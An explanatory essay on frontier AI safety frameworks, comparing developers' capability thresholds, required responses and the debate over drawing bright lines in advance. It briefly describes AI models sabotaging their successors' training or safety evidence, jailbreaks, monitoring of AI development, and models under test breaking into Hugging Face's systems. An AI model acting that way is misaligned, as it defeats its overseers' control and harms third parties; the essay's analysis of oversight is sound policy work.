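# Can safety lines for frontier AI be drawn in the right places years in advance?

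## What is a bright line for AI, and why write one in advance?

A bright line is a rule with a fixed trigger and a fixed consequence, both settled beforehand, so that applying it takes little judgement. In AI safety, the trigger is usually an ability that a model might one day have, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The consequence is that the model's developer must add protections, hold back a release, or stop training. The leading developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) have published policies that contain such lines, generally called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Its thorough rewrite in February 2026 reopened an argument about whether anyone can draw these lines in the right places before the abilities exist.

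### Rules and standards

Lawyers have argued over bright lines for much longer than AI developers have. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses traffic law to explain the choice between rules, which draw bright lines, and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule because the car's speed alone settles the legal result. A law that drivers go "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. To apply it, a court has to look at the driving conditions and decide what speed was reasonable.

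In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write because the drafters must think through the cases beforehand. Standards take less work to write but more to use, because people have to guess what a court will think and the court has to work it out each time.

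Few real laws are pure rules or pure standards. Korobkin describes a spectrum between the two, on which a speed limit moves towards a standard if judges keep excusing fast drivers. A vague duty to provide habitable housing acquires a rule about heating once courts treat an earlier ruling that an unheated flat is uninhabitable as settling the matter. Most of the lines in AI developers' policies fall somewhere in the middle. They may set a definite consequence but define the trigger with a phrase like "significantly help", which somebody has to interpret. A regulator can also choose a different level of specificity for each requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines how specific the requirement should be for each of nine frontier AI safety practices, separately for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards.

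### One line, worked through

Bright lines in AI usually take the form of if-then commitments, which are promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He is concerned that a model might provide the expert help a would-be attacker lacks, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make a chemical or biological weapon.

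The "if" half is a capability threshold, a described or measured level of ability at which the developer has to respond. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire and sets it at the point where a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

The "then" half lists the safeguards that reduce the risk from the capability. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model to users only in settings where even a determined one would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own restrictions. A developer might add a second AI system that checks for harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that encode what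 it has learned, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to be able to steal them, because anyone with a copy can undo the refusal training. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

The capability evaluation comes between the two halves. It is a test or study meant to show whether a model has the ability in question. In the ideal study, researchers would give determined people with no relevant training a laboratory and the model, give a control group the laboratory without the model, and count how many in each group produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers approximate it. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can also have a human expert act as a future model over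 a chat channel, to find out at which steps novices most need help. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model written questions in biology and chemistry.

Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them would probably make a poor weapons adviser, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. A high score is weaker evidence, though, because the model may still be far from dangerous. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, introducing the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near rather than waiting for proof that it has arrived.

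### Why the lines came before the capabilities

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023 to deal with risks that were not yet present but might emerge quickly. Large language models were essentially chat interfaces at the time, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. By 2026, models could browse the web, write and run code, use computers and carry out long sequences of actions on their own.

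In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, Anthropic compared AI models to cars. If each new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost, its maker would need to check every model for new powers and have a procedure ready in case it found one.

Karnofsky gives more practical reasons for writing a line early. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what should happen if it does. Safeguards also take time to build, and a company that expects the capability by a certain year can work backwards to decide whom to hire and what to develop. Anthropic hoped the policy would be a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. It also hoped rivals would copy the policy and governments might later turn its contents into law.

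Anthropic (2023) spelled out its safety lines only a short way in advance. It modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and called its grades AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined ASL-2, which fitted its model of the day, Claude 2, and ASL-3, the next level up. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It wrote that trying to define every level at once would "almost certainly not stand the test of time".

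Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to start to apply "in the next year or two", and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after publication. Its estimate of the timing was good, but that is weak evidence about lines drawn further ahead, because the company had left those mostly undefined.

### From one company's policy to law

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became the separate organisation METR. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September 2023. In October the British government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling". Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) later assessed Anthropic's policy against that guidance in *Responsible Scaling*. They praised the policy as a first step but judged its risk thresholds too high and too loosely specified.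 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Also in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this sort, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development, so a published policy does not always include a bright line.

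Legislators then began to make publication a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developers choose those thresholds themselves. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice accompanying the AI Act must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they have to draw at least one line in advance. New York's RAISE Act is similar to the Californian law.

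The company policies have kept changing in the meantime. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

### Placement, detection and obedience

Arguments about these policies often run together three problems that need different remedies: placement, detection and obedience.

A line is badly placed if it is over-inclusive, catching safe cases, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is both, because it forbids driving at 70 on an empty, dry motorway and permits 60 in fog. A line that starts in the right place can also become outdated. *Rules and Reversibility*, a law review article, gives the hypothetical example of a limit of 60 that suits nearly all of today's cars, though lawmakers can already foresee cars and roads that would make 80 safe.

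Detection is whether anyone can tell that a model has crossed the line. For many dangerous capabilities, the available tests are poor. Anthropic has reported a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models do too well on quick tests for the company to argue that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Even a perfectly placed threshold would be of little use to a developer in that position unless its policy also specified what to do when the evidence is unclear.

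Obedience is a question of whether the developer will keep its promise when doing so is against its interests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But Anthropic could amend that commitment. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026 that the policy had always been open to revision. He added that Anthropic had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

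The February 2026 rewrite shows how easily the three get mixed up. Anthropic dropped several earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky saw this mainly as fixing a design flaw, because he thought the old requirements had been pushing safety work in the wrong direction. His complaint was about placement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the same change as a matter of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises, which is a complaint about obedience. Both could be right, since a line may be badly placed and its author may also be glad of an excuse to remove it. An outsider who sees only the new text will struggle to tell how much each contributed.

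The remedies don't substitute for one another either. Outside auditors may improve detection, and a law like California's may improve compliance, but neither will correct a line that is in the wrong place. A duty to comply makes a misplaced line a bigger problem, because the developer must then follow it, or at least amend it publicly, even where following it does nothing for safety.

Critics of early lines, including some people who helped design them, argue that nobody can foresee the technology well enough, so a commitment fixed years ahead will tend to force the wrong action or miss the real danger. Defenders reply that a company that waits to decide until a valuable model is ready will decide in its own favour.

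## Which lines have AI developers written down?

METR found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies. Seven of them are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and the table below gives at least one line from each. The other two, Magic and G42, are smaller developers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Google DeepMind pairs them with early-warning evaluations, tests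 meant to show when a model is getting close to one. In April 2026 it added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the table uses the wording that METR collected in December 2025, and any of the four may have revised its policy since.

OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI (2026) says it published the document in May 2026 to show how its practices align with Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the state's law, so a stricter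 promise in the developer's other document may have no legal force.

In the table, "uplift" means the extra help a person gets from a model, and a "zero-day exploit" is an attack on a software flaw as yet unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers (AI systems that check for dangerous content), access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls.

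| Developer | Version and date | Risk area | Trigger | Required response | Release or development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Mainly release |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers | Mainly release |
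| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (sabotage) | Widely trusted system could plausibly cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later catastrophe | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in a published report | Neither |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Automated research and development | Model can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed report | Development; delays to either depend on rivals |
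| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release | Both |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, Critical | Model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a threat with no human involved | Halt further development until Critical safeguards exist on paper | Development |
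| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Cybersecurity, High | Model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Security controls; safeguards for release and for large-scale internal use | Both |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Cybersecurity, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | Halt, as above | Development |
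| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | AI self-improvement, High | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Security controls | Development |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | AI self-improvement, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt, as above | Development |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026; trigger from 3.0, as quoted by METR | CBRN weapons, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" gain uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Mitigations, with conditions for halting | Both |
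| Meta | As quoted by METR, December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk | Both |
| Microsoft | As quoted by METR, December 2025 | CBRN weapons, Critical | Model "significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled actor", or helps an expert make a highly dangerous novel threat | Mitigations, with conditions for halting | Both |
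| Amazon | As quoted by METR, December 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research | Capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" | "apply appropriate safeguards", with conditions for halting release | Release |
| xAI | As quoted by METR, December 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that xAI "may utilize" | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release | Release |

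The companies draw lines for different risks. OpenAI has two lines for hacking, but Anthropic has none among its four thresholds. Meta has no line for automated AI research. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons for further study but sets no threshold for them, and Anthropic dropped them in February 2026. The same model could therefore cross a serious line at one company and none at another.

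### What the triggers describe

The weapons thresholds mostly depend on how skilled the person being helped is. Anthropic's threshold covers help for someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's "novice" has much the same background. Microsoft puts meaningful help for someone with that level of education at its High level, and reserves Critical for a model that enables a low-skilled person to overcome the barriers or helps an expert make something new and highly dangerous. G42's threshold covers help for someone with only introductory biology. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources instead of their skill.

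A model that could coach a science graduate through making a known weapon, but could give little help to anyone less qualified, would cross Anthropic's first line and reach High at both OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies seem to fear much the same event, but they have not agreed on how unskilled the attacker must be before the strictest response applies.

A model's help also has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps the line from moving when other companies' models improve. Meta's word "uniquely" has no date attached, so Meta could argue that its model is under the line because a rival's model already gives the same help, even though the danger to the public might be no smaller.

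Other triggers describe what a model can do by itself. OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Its High level in cybersecurity covers models that can automate attacks or the discovery of useful flaws. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called that threshold "pretty vague" and pointed out that models might greatly increase what human hackers can do before the models can automate anything. If so, the threshold misses models it should cover. The High level's definition also mentions removing "existing bottlenecks", which might be broad enough to include these models, but only if OpenAI reads it that way.

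Anthropic's sabotage line is unusual because it depends partly on how the company uses its own model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting independently and deceiving people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this threshold "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", and the definition has stayed the same. A developer could cross the line by giving an existing model more access, and step back by taking that access away. In the near term, sabotage is most likely inside an AI company, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

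Two companies in the table define a threshold by how much a model speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level requires a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the old pace. Anthropic requires the rate of progress to double. That looks much easier to reach, but the companies are measuring different things, and OpenAI's Critical level can also be triggered by a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could come first.

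OpenAI calls the one-fifth test a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm that the test had been met, research would have been running at five times its former speed for months. That is late for a threshold meant to keep new risks from arriving faster than people can find and deal with them.

The fourth kind of trigger is a test score. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A number seems clearer than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", but it is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and a developer could stay under a numerical line by testing without much effort. In xAI's policy, METR found neither an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities nor a timetable for evaluations. Microsoft prefers descriptions to numbers because, it says, they give "important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment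 is young.

### What a crossing obliges the developer to do

The most common consequence of crossing a line is stronger safeguards. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include protections for released models, and eleven include security for the model weights. But these commitments can be weak. Amazon commits to "appropriate" safeguards, which leaves most of the decision for later. Anthropic's line for non-novel weapons now requires the company to maintain protections it already has, so another model crossing that line would not by itself force a change.

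A stricter consequence is to withhold the model. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment. Amazon and xAI set such conditions for deployment but not for development, so their policies would allow them to keep training a model they consider too dangerous to release.

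The nearest thing to a classic bright line is OpenAI's response at its Critical threshold. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development". The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, because it had not written that standard when it wrote the threshold. Read literally, this means OpenAI could end the halt by writing the standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards to minimise the risk during development, which suggests that OpenAI must also put them into effect. The difference became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

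Meta's promise to stop development applies only if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. If Meta believes it has a workable safeguard, development can continue. That may be sensible, but the outcome then depends on judging both whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguard will work.

Crossing some of Anthropic's lines mainly requires the company to report on the model. When a model crosses the sabotage threshold, Anthropic must describe the model's abilities, its tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The threshold for automated research requires more. Anthropic must pursue ambitious security projects, collect logs of all critical development activity and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. It must also test its models' behaviour systematically,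 get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and have an external party review the resulting report.

Besides this list, Anthropic sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do at the same threshold. Developers should make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a powerful state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. They should show that malicious employees, including the chief executive, could not do so either. And they should show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. These requirements are much more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if its rivals do not.

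Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model over the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation. If one rival is careful and another is not, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

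### One threshold, word by word

Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains several numbers, but applying it still takes a great deal of judgement. In the paraphrase below, italics mark the terms that need interpreting.

Anthropic treats the threshold as met if it determines either that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to automation, rather than to extra staff, computing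 power or general productivity, such that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

The factor of five makes the cost condition fairly clear. Full substitution is much harder to establish. No company is likely to stop using its researchers just to test whether models can replace them, so someone will have to extrapolate from smaller tasks.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example in which, in a normal year, developers triple the computing power they use and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply, so two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, and a year at double the rate would have to bring roughly the same gain. An 18-fold gain would be too small, and a 30-fold gain would be only about one and a half times the normal rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would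 not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The arithmetic is exact, but effective scaleup is only an example. The threshold refers to aggregate capabilities, and the policy doesn't specify an index for measuring them. Two reasonable people could choose different sets of tests and get different growth rates from the same models.

The baseline is harder to establish. Anthropic has to compare present progress with progress without significant help from AI, which it can no longer observe directly once its researchers use AI every day. It can use older data or an estimate, but it then has to work out why progress sped up. A company that is hiring researchers, buying chips and giving its staff better models at the same time will struggle to separate the effects. The word "plausible" sets a low standard of proof for the cause, so uncertainty about it should count towards a crossing. The last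 condition sets a higher standard, because further acceleration must be likely.

In a July 2026 revision, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it were much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that the steady trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement. In the same revision, it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

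Outsiders have had the same difficulty. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but did not reach a definite answer on whether Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold. It thought this was "plausible", though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

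A few days later, in a securities filing dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The word "expect" mattered because the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In February the working test had been whether "a model could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. A test framed around a single model might have given a different answer in November.

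Developers can make vague terms more precise. Anthropic's line for novel weapons refers to a "well-resourced team" and "a small number" of leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and that the specialists might number in the hundreds. In another footnote, it defines the harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse. An evaluator could at least begin to design a study from that description.

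Insiders make the final decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee has oversight.

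### How the frameworks compare

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, protections for deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full testing of capabilities, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a process for updating the policy. METR gives no overall grades, but counting the elements in its lists gives a rough order. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and NVIDIA's five each, and Cohere's four.

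These totals show which topics a policy covers but very little about how strict it is. OpenAI's instruction to halt at Critical and Meta's promise to stop if mitigation fails earn the same mark. The comparison also used Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 rewrite. Two companies have said that they might stop without naming an ability that would make them do it. Naver has conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA has conditions for halting development, but METR found capability thresholds in neither company's policy.

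In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund find that the rewritten policy places "relatively modest" obligations on Anthropic regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had previously committed to adopting, in future, a level of security intended to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. It now recommends that level for the industry instead. The company has also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

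Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the modest obligations that remain. The policy does require an outside review of a Risk Report when a model has crossed the automated research threshold, which they call "a very high bar", and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to arrange a review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

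They reacted negatively at first but became more favourable after closer study. They came to value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead. On this view, a policy can become more informative even as it becomes weaker as a set of bright lines. Outsiders benefit from this trade-off only if the reports are candid and somebody can act on them.

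### An older pledge about a rival

OpenAI wrote down a very different line in its 2018 Charter, five years before the first frontier safety framework. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

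The consequence is more drastic than anything in the table, since a company would stop competing and help a competitor instead. The trigger includes a probability and a deadline, but OpenAI would have to estimate the probability itself, with limited knowledge of the rival's work, and decide whether the rival shared its values and cared enough about safety. It could doubt any of these in good faith and so avoid the obligation. Anthropic's promises to delay have a similar weakness, because they also depend on what a company can find out about its competitors.

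## Why would a line written years ahead end up in the wrong place?

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case against early lines in his February 2026 post about Anthropic's rewritten policy. He had helped to create the design he was criticising, but he had also led the rewrite and was defending his employer's decision to abandon much of that design. He called any rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its author anticipated the future well, but can make it harder to do the right thing if they didn't.

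The argument has four premises:

1. A fixed commitment does good only if its author foresaw the circumstances well enough to choose the right action.
2. People writing about frontier AI years ahead often cannot foresee that much.
3. Keeping a misjudged commitment does real harm, beyond the wasted effort.
4. Companies find published commitments hard to change, so they live with their mistakes for a long time.

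Karnofsky concludes that companies should make fewer commitments whose implications they don't understand, and rely more on public goals that they can revise.

Someone writing a safety commitment doesn't always need to predict events in detail, because some actions are worth taking in most futures. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules led it to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes it would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the RSP. He isn't sure the result was worth all the effort, but he counts it as a partial success. He thinks that the less confident an author is that a commitment is good across many futures, the more the author should worry about making it.

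Karnofsky describes several ways a poor requirement can do harm. The people who care most about safety often do the work a policy creates, so a poor requirement takes them away from better projects. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and people may come to dislike safety rules in general. His main example is security at Anthropic, which put much of its effort into a few measures for protecting model weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave its network. He worries that it neglected more ordinary security work as a result. But he also calls those limits a reasonable use of energy, so the example shows a debatable priority more than a clear harm.

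It is doubtful that voluntary policies are hard to revise, since Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years. But small changes are easier than large ones. Karnofsky began pushing for the 2026 rewrite in February 2025, and the change took a year.

Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim about foresight.

### Choosing the wrong danger

A line written years ahead may cover a risk that later seems minor, or omit one that turns out to matter. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category for persuasion. Its Critical level described a model whose content could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief they had reason to resist. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, sixteen months after publishing it, saying that persuasion did not meet the framework's specific definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described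 the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning entirely unpersuasive. He agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think that excused OpenAI from responding too. A year later, OpenAI gave harmful manipulation a risk tier in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

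OpenAI clearly changed its mind about whether persuasion needed a line in its main framework, but it is much less clear which decision was the mistake. If OpenAI was wrong to include persuasion in 2023, this is a good example of poor foresight. But the mistake may have been removing it in 2025, in which case the early line was in a sensible place and the revision made things worse.

An author can also name the right kind of danger but misjudge where it will first appear. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical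 capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Most of that framework was about three years old, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### A danger that arrives gradually

The original plan for responsible scaling policies needed a line early enough that a company stopping there would not already have put the public at serious risk. The line also had to come late enough that the company's evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line" to meet both requirements.

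A line is hard to place because there is a range of capability, which Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity", where tests can prove neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Suppose, for illustration, that capability runs from 0 to 100, and that tests can rule out serious danger only up to 40 and prove it only above 80. A company that stops at 40 will be asking others to stop long before it can convince them, while one that waits until 80 may have been running a serious risk since 40.

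Anthropic's experience in biology is the main evidence that a developer can go for months without being able to show whether a risk is low or high. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic explained that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It had found its preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and because it was itself uncertain, it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

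But a developer can decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that its model had crossed the line. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 when it could say only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Both companies acted at the lower edge of the grey zone, so the zone is a much smaller problem for safeguards that a company can adopt alone than for measures that make sense only if other companies adopt them too.

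Not all grey zones last as long as the one in biology. On 7 August, OpenAI first said that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. One plausible reason is that researchers can test a software attack in a closed environment, but nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment on a biological weapon. Karnofsky may have generalised too far from the hardest case. Still, OpenAI had settled only whether the model met a definition. Persuading a government that the model made a catastrophe likely would have taken more evidence.

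### Safeguards that nobody can build yet

A line may have the right trigger but require the wrong response. Karnofsky says that he and others chose safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, rather than what a company could achieve in the time available. Robustness to jailbreaks under ASL-3 turned out to be ambitious but possible, but he thinks the goals for higher levels were nowhere near achievable.

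Anthropic had left those levels mostly undefined, but people generally understood them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Anthropic cites a report on such protection by RAND, a research organisation. RAND's strictest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. RAND called meeting it "currently not possible" and thought that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

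Karnofsky could see Anthropic meeting such a requirement in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The people preparing for the higher level could attempt long shots that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he is trying to beat his own best time than when he is trying to set a world record.

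He accepted such goals at first because he assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would object to anything impossible. He also thought that some goals that looked impossible might become possible, since nobody knew how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that an agreed aim would be useful even if nobody yet knew how to reach it. He did not expect people to treat the goals as hard promises that a company would keep on its own and find very difficult to revise.

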